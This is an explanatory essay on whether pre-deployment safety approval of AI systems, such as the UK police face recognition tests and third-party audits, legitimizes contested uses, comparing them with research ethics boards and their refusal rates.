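# Does Pre-Deployment Safety Approval Legitimize AI Uses That Should Be Questioned?

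## The question and the approval systems it concerns

Pre-deployment safety approval means assessing an AI system before anyone uses it and using the result to decide whether the use may go ahead. The assessment can be a laboratory test, a questionnaire that an agency fills in or a certificate from an outside firm. Supporters value it for catching harmful systems early. Critics say it can also turn a disputed use into an accepted one without anyone asking whether the use is right. Research ethics boards have played a similar role in research on human beings for half a century, and their record can help check this criticism.

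### A face recognition test and what the police drew from it

South Wales Police began trialling live face recognition in 2017. Cameras film a crowd, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop a person the software has matched. Ed Bridges took the force to court after the cameras scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a peaceful protest. According to ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023), the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that the force had breached privacy and data protection law. It also found that the force had not done all it could to check the software for bias by race or sex. The force stopped using the cameras.

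The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, then tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Test subjects walked through the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and the laboratory later replayed the video against watchlists containing their photographs and up to 178,000 others. At its default setting, the software recognised 89% of the subjects. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences in recognition between ethnic groups and between men and women were not statistically significant. At looser settings, the software falsely matched more Black subjects than Asian or White ones, and Mansfield advised the police to use the default setting or a stricter one.

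South Wales Police announced on the day the study was published that it would bring the cameras back. Its chief constable, Jeremy Vaughan, said the force could now better show that its use of the technology was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate". Mansfield set out to measure accuracy, compare it across demographic groups and advise on settings. The study's objectives did not include assessing whether the police should scan crowds at all.

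Opponents focused on that point. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, responded to the study by calling live face recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance". A lawyer for Liberty, another civil liberties group, called it "oppressive by design" in Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*. Both groups also raised discrimination, and others have attacked the test itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* describes the test as central evidence for the London deployments and criticizes its data for representing younger people poorly, though a better test would not have answered the objection to surveillance.

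In November 2026 the UK government promised a specific law on police face recognition, nine years after the technology's first trial in Wales. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also announces mandatory bias testing and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. According to the same announcement, the algorithm in government-funded camera vans has already been independently tested.

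### Two questions that a single approval can blur

Judging whether an AI system works safely involves examining its error rates, failures and unequal performance, while judging whether it should be used for a particular purpose involves considering whether that purpose is acceptable, who bears the burdens and who has the right to decide. A use is contested if people dispute whether it is acceptable even if the system works as specified. Examples include lie detection at borders and scanning a shopping street for the faces of wanted people.

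The first question bears on the second. A system that misidentifies people too often fails on both, so a bad test result can be enough to rule a use out, though a good result is not enough to justify it. Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned 144,366 people in six deployments in 2022 and made eight arrests. At one error per 6,000 people, a scan of that size would produce about 24 false alerts. Laboratory tests can measure the error rate, but they cannot determine whether eight arrests justify 24 false alerts and the scanning of everyone else. Accuracy also strengthens some objections, such as the fear of being identifiable everywhere. Mansfield found that in the kind of search officers run to match a photographed face against a database, the software put the right person first every time.

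Official language often treats the questions as one. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, which introduces a later test of a rival product, explains that using the technology ethically requires understanding its accuracy and equal performance across groups. That is true, but it doesn't address most of what the opponents were asking.

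A court had told the police to look harder for bias, and they did. The laboratory's work was a pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test that yields findings, and it became an approval when the force acted on it. An approval regime is any arrangement in which an assessment before use decides, or people take it to decide, whether a system or project goes ahead. The laboratory's work fits the second part of that definition, because nobody had given the laboratory the power to permit or forbid anything.

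### Legitimacy in fact and legitimacy in principle

"Legitimize" has two meanings here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive meaning to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe it is. Weber named tradition, faith in a leader and trust in legality as sources of that belief. An approval draws on trust in legality, since it shows that someone followed the proper steps. In the normative meaning, a decision must meet a standard to deserve acceptance, whatever people believe.

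A decision has legitimacy in fact when people or institutions accept it as rightful, and legitimacy in principle when it merits that acceptance. Each can exist without the other. Surveys, court rulings and purchasing decisions can show legitimacy in fact. Legitimacy in principle has to be argued for, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Some hold that a fair procedure is enough, and others that the substance of the decision must be acceptable too. Readers who take the first view will give an honest review more credit than those who take the second.

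The legitimation effect of an approval is how much it increases acceptance of a use, compared with the same use without approval. Such an increase is not in itself an abuse. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) openly want outside audits to raise confidence in AI companies, provided that the confidence is justified. The critics object to acceptance that extends to things the reviewers did not examine.

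### How a research ethics board works

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). Several scandals led to the US system, and the best known is the Tuskegee syphilis study. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US Public Health Service enrolled 600 Black men in 1932, 399 of whom had syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. It did not obtain their informed consent, and researchers told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. After the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, an advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified" and the government ended it.

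The Tuskegee syphilis study, the worst known case in the history that gave rise to ethics boards, had already undergone a kind of review. In 1969 a CDC committee considered the study and decided that it should continue.

Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. The Act made review boards a condition of federal health research grants and created a national commission to identify ethical principles for research. The commission set out three in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who cannot. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm and increase benefit. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Here the commission cited Tuskegee, where disadvantaged men bore the burden of research on a disease that also affected other people.

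US boards now follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services' version, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information.

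To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge, and that the selection of participants is equitable. The board also checks the arrangements for informed consent, privacy and, where appropriate, monitoring the data for safety. It considers the risks of the research itself, but under the rule it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results.

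The board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse it. Approval under the full procedure requires a majority of the members present at a meeting. A single experienced member may conduct a faster review of a low-risk study, but only the full procedure can end in a refusal. When the board refuses a study, it gives the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond. Officials of the institution may block an approved study, but they cannot authorize one without the board's approval. The board can later suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

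A reviewer's capacity to refuse consists of the authority, independence, information and time it needs to say no and have that decision hold. On paper, a US board has much of this capacity. The regulation gives the board authority, but its independence is less certain because all but one of its members may work for the institution whose research they judge.

### The AI counterparts and what they can block

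AI has no single equivalent of the board. Developers decide for themselves whether to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. After a bad test result, a company can hold back its model or release it anyway. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine models and report their findings, but they generally cannot stop a release.

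The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, and the provider often carries out the assessment itself. Once these duties apply, a provider may not lawfully put a high-risk system on the EU market without the assessment. Public agencies in several countries complete impact assessments for systems they want to use, typically by giving written answers about a system's purpose and risks. An agency can drop its plan as a result, but an outsider can seldom make it do so.

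Third-party verification brings in an outside organisation to check a developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give such assessors non-public information under private contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Such an assessor can decline to vouch for a model but cannot keep it off the market. Recent US proposals would go further by creating independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the government to certify AI systems against set requirements. Some of the proposals add a safe harbour, a legal rule that reduces liability for those who obtained an approval or followed a standard. A certificate could then be valuable to a company even if the company could release its system without one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*,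 published in September 2026, warns that a badly built system of assessors could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It also lists proposals for a government body that would approve AI systems before release, which would come closest to an ethics board's veto.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The charge that approval legitimizes questionable uses combines several claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

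One concern is that reviewers seldom reject applications. The obvious measure is the refusal rate, the share of submitted applications that are finally rejected. But a low rate could mean either that reviewers approve everything without real scrutiny, or that applicants who expect a review never submit their worst projects and fix the rest during the process. Measuring a board's effect requires comparing the projects it approves with the projects that would have gone ahead without it, in the form they would have taken.

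Another claim is that the disputed question lies outside the reviewers' scope. Such a scope limit can be a rule or a habit, and legal texts and meeting minutes can show whether one exists. A narrow technical review does little damage if a parliament or court takes up the question anyway, but considerable damage if politicians let the matter rest because a review has taken place. In the Welsh case, Big Brother Watch complained in 2023 that Parliament had never debated live face recognition, but the lack of debate began before the laboratory's test, so the test cannot have caused all of it.

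Critics also claim that compliance becomes symbolic, meaning that organisations adopt the visible measures a rule requires, such as a committee or an audit, without changing the conduct the rule is meant to change. Counting completed forms cannot detect this. Investigators have to compare conduct before and after the rule, or between organisations the rule covers and similar ones it does not.

The last claim is that approval has a legitimation effect, meaning that it raises acceptance of the use. Experiments can test this by comparing acceptance of the same use, described to the same kind of audience, with and without the approval. A single case doesn't allow that comparison. Support for police face recognition, for example, may come from the laboratory's result, from the arrests that forces publicise, or from attitudes that people held before either.

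The charge of legitimation depends mostly on the claims about scope and acceptance. Suppose a board rejects half the projects it receives but may not consider their purpose. Its approvals will look hard to get, but they will contain no judgment on the disputed use. A high refusal rate could then make the problem worse, because it gives the public better reason to trust the board. If approval has no effect on acceptance, the charge fails, leaving only a complaint about weak review.

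### Where research and deployment differ

Evidence from ethics boards applies to these claims only to the extent that reviewing research resembles approving AI. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) describes institutional review boards as a familiar model that people were already turning to for AI health studies, and examines whether the boards are equipped for the work. Applying the model to AI deployed outside research takes it further from its original purpose.

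Consent is the largest difference. After a board approves a study, each participant normally still decides whether to take part, and under the Common Rule can withdraw at any time without penalty. The board's approval therefore only allows researchers to ask. Nobody asks a person walking past a police camera in central Cardiff for consent, so an approval of the cameras has to justify their use by itself. However, a board may waive consent for some minimal-risk studies that researchers could not practicably carry out otherwise.

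A study also has a defined scope. *The Belmont Report* describes research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, usually under a written protocol that states its objective and procedures. A board can read the protocol and know roughly what will happen. Deployed AI systems, however, change as developers update them and users find new purposes for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

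A board reviewing a study protects participants whom the researchers recruit and whose risks it can list. An AI system may affect everyone who passes a camera or applies for a benefit, as well as people who never come into contact with the system. A method that adds up risks to known individuals has trouble accounting for effects on a whole neighbourhood or on the freedom to protest.

Limiting review to research leaves gaps. The commission separated research from the practice of accepted therapy, which Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) call a "segregation model" in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*. Routine police use of face recognition is neither research nor therapy for the person scanned. Even a formal trial of software for a public benefit programme could escape full board review in the United States, because the Common Rule exempts many federally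 backed studies of such programmes.

Some of these differences strengthen the critics' case. An AI approval has fewer other safeguards behind it than a research approval because it lacks consent and a fixed protocol, so a failing that does limited harm in research could do more in deployment. The record of ethics boards is a better guide to how reviewers behave than to how the public responds. It shows whether people who work for an institution turn down its projects, and what they do when applications pile up. But few people ever hear that a board has approved a study, whereas the police in South Wales announced their test result to the press.

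## Theories of how procedure produces acceptance

Max Weber considered trust in legality a source of legitimacy, but he did not explain how a procedure makes people accept a result they dislike. Later theorists tried to explain this, and they disagree about whose acceptance a procedure produces. Some focus on the people who take part, while others focus mainly on outsiders, such as courts and funders, who see only that a procedure took place. The difference matters for AI because the people a system affects rarely take part in its approval. Most of the theories came from work on courts, schools, employers and drug regulation, so applying them to AI means extending them.

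### How taking part commits the loser

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (roughly, "legitimation through proceedings", 1969) that modern societies contain too many conflicting views, and make too many decisions, for people to judge each decision on its merits. He therefore called a political system legitimate if people comply with its decisions, whatever they think of them. The book has no English translation, but *The Challenge of Stability* (Shulman, 2023) sets out its argument in detail.

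Luhmann's main example is a lawsuit. Both sides enter it because the outcome is open and each hopes to win. As litigants they have to be consistent, so everything they say limits what they can say later. Luhmann compared this to a funnel, in which a grievance that many people might have shared becomes one person's narrow claim. In Machura's example, a complaint that could have rallied tenants across a city becomes an everyday quarrel between one tenant and one landlord. The litigants also show respect for the court and argue under its rules, which makes it awkward for the loser to attack the court or the rules afterwards.

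A procedure can produce acceptance even if the loser disagrees with the verdict. Luhmann expected some losers to stay bitter and complain, but he thought other people would come to see them as troublemakers and avoid the subject. This works only if those other people accept the verdict, which Luhmann thought they would if they knew that anyone could watch the proceedings, even if hardly anyone did. It also helps if the judge applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, this decision follows", because the judge can then direct criticism at the rule, whereas an official who is given a goal and free to choose the means has to answer for that choice.

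The mechanism has limits. Machura notes that Luhmann regarded a proceeding with a fixed outcome as mere ritual, and that judges have to appear independent. Organised groups may see through the process and use a lawsuit to mobilise supporters, whether they win or lose. Lehmann (2025), in *Sicher auf Sand*, reads Luhmann more kindly than most critics do, and takes Luhmann's book to be about how treating political controversies objectively makes defeat acceptable by preserving the losers' dignity.

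A laboratory test of an AI system has no losing party. People who walk past a police camera have made no argument and taken on no role in the test, so the procedure cannot commit them to anything. Luhmann's account predicts a stronger effect when an agency invites objectors to a hearing, asks them for specific concerns and then approves the system. Someone who spent the hearing arguing about error rates would find it harder to oppose the system altogether once those rates had improved. Without such participants, the procedure can only influence onlookers. A reviewer who applies a fixed accuracy threshold can attribute the result to the standard, much as a judge can point to the law. Luhmann's account also implies that an occasional refusal makes approvals more acceptable, because it shows that approval was not guaranteed.

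### How fair treatment changes the loser's view

The American psychologist Tom Tyler gives participants' feelings a much larger role. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had earlier argued that people value a chance to present their side because it helps the decision-maker reach a just result. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind argued that people also learn from a procedure how their society regards them. A judge who listens to a litigant, rather than sneering, treats them as a full member of the community.

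Machura lists the qualities Lind and Tyler found to matter: voice, neutrality, respect for a person's standing and rights, and a visible effort to do right by that person. Someone treated this way can lose a case and still trust the courts, while someone who wins without such treatment can come away trusting them less. Many experiments and court surveys support this pattern. In Luhmann's theory, people who lose give up because they are alone, whereas in Tyler's, fair treatment leaves them thinking better of the authority than they would have after unfair treatment.

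The effect depends on people seeing themselves as part of the community the authority represents. In a Dutch prison study that Machura cites, most inmates judged guards by how fairly they behaved, but a hard core who saw themselves as society's opponents looked only at what they got. People who already regard the police as hostile may react the same way to a hearing about police cameras.

Tyler's theory predicts that an approval will increase acceptance most when affected people can speak to a neutral reviewer and get an explanation. A visibly fair hearing could also reassure people who did not attend, but a questionnaire that an agency fills in by itself gives affected people neither a hearing nor an explanation. The theory concerns whether people see a decision as legitimate, and courteous treatment can raise acceptance of a bad decision as well as a good one. An agency could therefore,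 in principle, win support for a contested use by listening politely to objections without seriously considering refusal. Luhmann's account suggests that this would stop working once people noticed that refusal was impossible.

### Structures that reassure outsiders

In a 1977 article, the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan wrote about organisations that need the confidence of funders, regulators and the public. Such an organisation gets money and support more easily if it adopts the structures these outsiders expect, whether or not those structures help with its work. Following the official procedures closely can get in the way of the work, so the organisation decouples the two. It keeps the structures, lets staff carry on much as before and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Schools, one of their examples, check teachers' credentials carefully but seldom inspect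 the teaching.

On this account, a company or agency would set up an AI review committee, give it a charter and keep good records of its meetings. The committee would rarely refuse anything, because refusals interrupt the work. Outsiders would be reassured that the committee existed, without asking what it had changed.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, extended this account to the courts in her work on employment discrimination. US civil rights law banned discrimination but left employers unsure what counted as compliance. Lawyers and personnel managers advised them to adopt anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which spread until they looked like the normal way to comply. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Employers thus helped to define the law that was supposed to constrain them,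 a process Edelman called legal endogeneity. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarizes the result as practices that seem to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

Edelman's process is most likely where the law is ambiguous, the law's results are hard to measure and organisations rely on professionals to interpret it. A duty to make AI "safe" or "fair" could easily meet all these conditions. A safe harbour would also make the process much quicker, because a legislature could give weight to a certificate from the day the law took effect. The employers Edelman studied had to wait for judges to start giving weight to their policies.

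Symbolic structures can do some good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managerialization, the recasting of legal duties in management's terms, is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Even a grievance procedure that an employer created for show gives employees a place to complain and creates a record that a lawyer can later demand. An AI impact assessment might do the same for people who want to challenge a system.

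The British accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why outside checks can have a similar problem. Inspecting an organisation's work directly is expensive and often requires knowledge auditors lack, so they tend to check the organisation's own controls, such as records, sign-offs and internal reviews. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can check. The auditor's report then reassures people who cannot inspect the work themselves, though it may establish little more than that a checking system exists. The audit's scope also narrows, because an auditor can easily verify that someone completed a risk assessment but not that the system's purpose is acceptable.

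*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, draws on research showing that inadequate audits can hide a system's faults and lend it credibility. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence what the reports reveal. It proposes that AI evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined and what access they had. This would at least let readers see a report's limits.

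Power's account fits AI assessments that use questionnaires or certify a company's risk management better than it fits direct tests, such as the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the face recognition software.

### Whether acceptance is deserved

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Luhmann's account of legitimacy explained only why people obey. He argued that a government that asks people to obey a law implies that it could justify the law to them. A procedure can legitimize a decision only indirectly, through authorities that people must have reason to recognise. Saying that a decision followed the proper steps does not explain why it is right, because one can also ask why those steps are right.

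Habermas also accused Luhmann of helping technocracy, a form of government that treats political choices as technical problems. In a technocracy, officials ask how to prevent malfunctions and avoid risks, and the public stops discussing what it wants to achieve. Habermas was writing around 1970 about the capitalist welfare state, but critics of AI safety approval make much the same complaint. A city can replace the question of whether to scan crowds with one about the rate of false matches, which few residents feel qualified to discuss.

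In Luhmann's defence, nobody can form a considered opinion on every government decision, and a society that waited for agreement would decide little. He later replied that his critics had read too much into the book, which described how disputes end and did not claim that procedures find the truth. Shulman finds Luhmann's explanation of compliance instructive but his redefinition of legitimacy unpersuasive. That seems right for AI approvals too. Luhmann may well explain why opposition fades after an approval, but this does not show that the use was acceptable.

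The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin tried to say when a procedure does confer legitimacy in principle. They were writing about health insurers and public health services, which have to decide which treatments to pay for even though reasonable people disagree about the priorities. Since no agreed principle settles these disputes, Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that the losing side could also regard as fair. They set four conditions:

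- The decision-maker publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the problem.
- People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can revise it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

The relevance condition is the hardest for a safety approval to meet. Suppose a police force publishes a full accuracy test, invites technical challenges and submits to an outside inspector. This process could give the public good reason to accept the accuracy figures, but it would not answer the objection to mass surveillance, which a fair-minded person would count as relevant. To meet the conditions for the use itself, the police or a legislature would have to give public reasons for scanning crowds and let people contest those reasons.

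Some critics would not be satisfied even then. Daniels and Sabin started from the case of a health service, which has to set limits because it cannot pay for everything. But a police force does not have to scan crowds, and someone who thinks the practice violates a basic right can hold that no procedure makes it acceptable.

### A veto that works before anyone applies

The theories of symbolic structure assume that review leaves the work mostly unchanged. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied a case in which review changed the work substantially. No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective for its intended uses. Carpenter (2007) points out in *Reputation and Power* that most agencies can act only against products already on the market, for instance with fines or seizures, while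 the FDA can keep a product off the market.

The FDA's veto affects companies even when the agency doesn't use it. In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter explained that companies may abandon an apparently promising drug midway through clinical trials because they expect the agency to reject it. These decisions rarely make the news and never appear in a count of refusals. The veto has this effect only if the threat is credible. Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's power to its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy, along with the fiercer image it shows to companies.

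A low refusal rate therefore fits Carpenter's theory as well as Meyer and Rowan's. To tell them apart, researchers would have to study what developers do before the decision. If Carpenter's mechanism operates in AI, developers will drop or redesign some systems because they expect a review, and they will do so more often when the reviewer can block a system. If Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling is the better description, developers will go ahead with the same systems and attach more documents.

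A reviewer can also have influence without a veto. Carpenter credits the FDA with "conceptual power", the ability to shape a field's methods and vocabulary, and cites the three phases of clinical trials, which regulators around the world copied. A government AI institute that cannot stop a release might still influence what every developer tests for. This could also narrow the debate, because questions the standard tests leave out would become harder to raise.

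Carpenter suspects that the FDA's testing requirements make the drug market more trustworthy as well as safer. This kind of legitimation is unobjectionable because it follows from real screening. But a company's reputation can also mislead reviewers. The interviewer cites Carpenter's finding that Merck's standing with FDA officials may have helped it win approval for the painkiller Vioxx despite early signs of safety problems.

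Drug approval is an easier case than many AI approvals in one respect. Few people object to treating arthritis, so finding that a painkiller is safe and effective settles most possible disputes about it. But people do object to using lie detectors at borders, and even if a regulator could credibly block unreliable ones, that would not settle whether reliable ones should be used there.

### Human oversight, ethics washing and legal form

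Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithmic decisions in government, and concluded that such policies legitimize the algorithms. He cites evidence that people often defer to faulty recommendations or override sound ones, so their oversight does not provide the protection that the policies promise. Yet the promise, he argues, makes the algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Nobody has to settle whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

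Human oversight takes place during use, but an agency can cite it before deployment as a reason to approve a disputed system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes such oversight as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Studies of people working with algorithms support the first half of Green's argument. The second half is an inference, because a survey of policy texts cannot measure whether human oversight made anyone more willing to accept an algorithm. Green still supports approval, but with a wider scope. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before it starts.

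Critics of technology companies make a related accusation of ethics washing, meaning that companies use ethics to improve their reputation without letting it constrain what they do. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) looked for signs of this in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a variant. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

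The counts suggest that OpenAI prefers to discuss safety and risk, as one would expect from Habermas's complaint about technocracy. They are little evidence of the company's conduct, because a developer can discuss fairness without using the word "ethics", and word counts do not show which projects it dropped. The accusation of ethics washing is also hard to disprove if critics call a company careless for having no ethics board and insincere for having one. To test the accusation, critics would have to say in advance what a sincere board would stop or change.

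In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives procedure more credit. Abiri distinguishes "thin" legality, meaning the visible forms of law such as published rules and consistent routines, from "thick" legality, which adds public authorship, reasons that ordinary people can follow and a chance to contest decisions. Thin legality can raise acceptance by itself. An experiment in China found that it did so even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri expects the same forms to help AI governance, but warns of "legitimacy-washing" when organisations publish rules that do not bind them or consult people without listening. Procedure lowers acceptance if people come to see it as just for show.

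Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about online posts, illustrates the limit of thin legality. Abiri argues that such a body can legitimize how a platform moderates speech, but cannot justify a private company having so much power over speech. Safety approval could likewise improve how an organisation uses a system without giving the organisation the right to use it. Abiri would have legislatures, agencies or other recognised public bodies adopt the most consequential rules. Like Luhmann and Tyler, though, Abiri is concerned with what people believe, and a public body can adopt an unjust rule by a procedure that everyone recognises.

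### When the charge of legitimation fails

If a review fixes the fault that people objected to, they ought to become more accepting of the system. A benefits agency that corrects a biased algorithm after an assessment has earned some of the trust it gains. This reasoning applies only to objections that a better system can meet, so it does not cover an objection to being scanned at all.

Review may also keep many dangerous systems out of use through Carpenter's mechanism. If it does, society may be better off with an approval regime even if it makes a few contested systems more acceptable than they should be. Critics could still be right about those few, but that would justify widening the review and hardly abolishing it. Their case is weakest where companies would otherwise release their systems unexamined, because even a narrow review would not be replacing anything better.

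The charge fails most clearly when an assessment reopens a closed dispute. A published assessment can tell people about a system they had never heard of and give them evidence against it. Organised groups are well placed to use this evidence, and they are also the groups Luhmann's mechanism is least able to isolate. In the Welsh face recognition case, the duty to check for bias first helped the opponents in court and then gave the police an answer to part of their objection.

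The table applies the theories to AI approval. It leaves out Habermas, and Daniels and Sabin, because they address what deserves acceptance rather than predict what people will accept.

| Theory | Refusals | Scope | Paperwork | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhmann | Some, because the outcome must look open | Narrows as objectors state specific claims | Holds participants to what they said | Rises as objectors become isolated, less so if they are organised |
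| Tyler | Matter less than fair treatment | People want to raise their own concerns | Does little without a hearing and an explanation | Rises after fair treatment, even among losers |
| Meyer and Rowan | Few, because they interrupt the work | Avoids the organisation's core work | Grows while practice stays the same | Rises until outsiders notice the gap |
| Edelman | Few, because organisations shape the standard | Organisations define compliance in their own terms | Becomes evidence in court | Rises among judges as the structures spread |
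| Power | Mostly for poor records and controls | Shrinks to what auditors can check | Grows to suit the auditor | Rises among people who cannot check for themselves |
| Carpenter | Few on record, with more projects abandoned earlier | Follows the reviewer's tests | Accompanies real changes to the product | Rises with the reviewer's reputation |
| Green | Few, because a promised safeguard takes their place | Omits whether to use the algorithm | Names a human overseer who cannot do the job | Rises without good reason |

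## Decision records: how often reviewers refuse

Published decision records show few refusals. In six countries, research ethics boards ultimately refused between 0% and about 6% of applications, and an EU grant programme refused one proposal out of more than 12,000 with a recorded outcome. Carpenter's theory and Meyer and Rowan's would both predict few refusals, so the counts alone cannot show which is right.

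### Refusals in six countries

The lowest refusal rate comes from Kyrgyzstan. In *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026) examined the records of the country's longest-standing board, which specialises in public health. Its rules allow it to reject studies, but it rejected none of the 138 applications it received in those five years. It approved 76 at once and 59 on condition that the researchers dealt with its comments. It sent the other three back for another full review, and one of them never returned. Kudaibergenova and Jain found that the board often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies in the applications, and that no lay members took part, although the board's procedures require them.

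Refusals were almost as rare in France. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) covered 25 of the country's 48 committees and found 16 rejections among 1,143 files from 1994, or 1.4%. *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* (Schober, Klee and Trautinger, 2024) reports that the ethics board of a private Austrian medical university rejected seven of the 450 applications it evaluated between 2018 and 2023.

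The ethics board of the tropical medicine faculty at Mahidol University in Thailand did not approve 2% of new clinical studies and 1% of non-clinical ones between January 2010 and September 2013. It received only 65 clinical studies, so 2% is about one study. Even so, the board was stricter than most. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) compared it with 183 organisations that had reported their figures to an accreditation body in 2012. Only about 10% of the boards in that comparison left 2% or more of their studies unapproved.

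England's refusal rate is somewhat higher, at least for drug trials. The Health Research Authority's *Annual report* on England's 64 committees covers 608 drug trials that received a final decision or were awaiting one after a first review in 2023–24. The committees approved 574 and refused 27, or 4%. Applicants can appeal, and a second committee then reviews the same application. Seven applicants for studies of all kinds appealed that year, and the second committee approved four of the applications. Seven appeals are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that some refusals depended on which committee received the application. For the UK as a whole, the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* reports 3,990 final opinions in 2025 and the median time they took, but not how many were unfavourable.

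The Israeli military's medical board has the highest clear refusal rate of the six. Hassidim, Kayouf and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, report that it rejected 19 of 329 proposals between 2013 and 2015, or 5.8%. The board rejected four studies because the risk to soldiers outweighed the possible benefit to them, and one because soldiers on a training course might not be able to consent freely. It rejected six over data security, two because they would have used up a scarce resource, and six as "not in the interest" of the medical corps. Only five of the 19 refusals were clearly about protecting participants. A higher refusal rate therefore doesn't prove better protection, because a board can also refuse a study for the sake of the institution.

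Some boards refuse studies over a community's role in the research. The Central HDEC, one of New Zealand's health and disability ethics committees, declined four applications in its 2024 reporting year because the researchers had not consulted the appropriate Māori groups enough or at all. The Northern A HDEC declined five for the same reason. These refusals show that a board can look beyond the risks to each participant if its rules require it to.

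### Withdrawals, pre-screening and an apparent outlier

Applications can also fail because researchers withdraw them. In the French sample, researchers withdrew 48 applications before approval, three times as many as the committees rejected. In Austria, they withdrew 49, seven times as many as were rejected. Counting withdrawals as refusals would raise the French rate from 1.4% to 5.6% and the Austrian rate from 1.6% to 12.4%.

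Some of these researchers probably gave up because they expected a refusal, but others had different reasons. At Mahidol, investigators withdrew six studies because of problems such as lost funding or a change of site, and the board closed eight more after the researchers did not reply for over six months. A board's records can't show its influence unless it asks why each applicant withdrew.

Pre-screening also keeps some refusals out of the count. In 2008, after a television exposé of an anthrax vaccine trial on soldiers, the Israeli military added a stage in which advisers help researchers prepare proposals before the board sees them. From 2013 to 2015, the advisers stopped 13 proposals whose flaws they considered unfixable. With these included, the military turned down 32 of 377 proposals, or 8.5%.

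*Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* (Tzeng, Wu and Hsu, 2015) reports that the board of a military hospital in Taiwan did not approve 56 of 215 proposals (26%) between 2008 and 2012. Most of the 56 may have been postponed rather than refused, so the figure may not contradict the general pattern. The paper counted a proposal as "not approved" if the board either advised against it or wanted to review it again after revision. The Austrian board postponed almost the same share, 114 of 450, at first evaluation because the applications needed major revision, and it finally refused seven.

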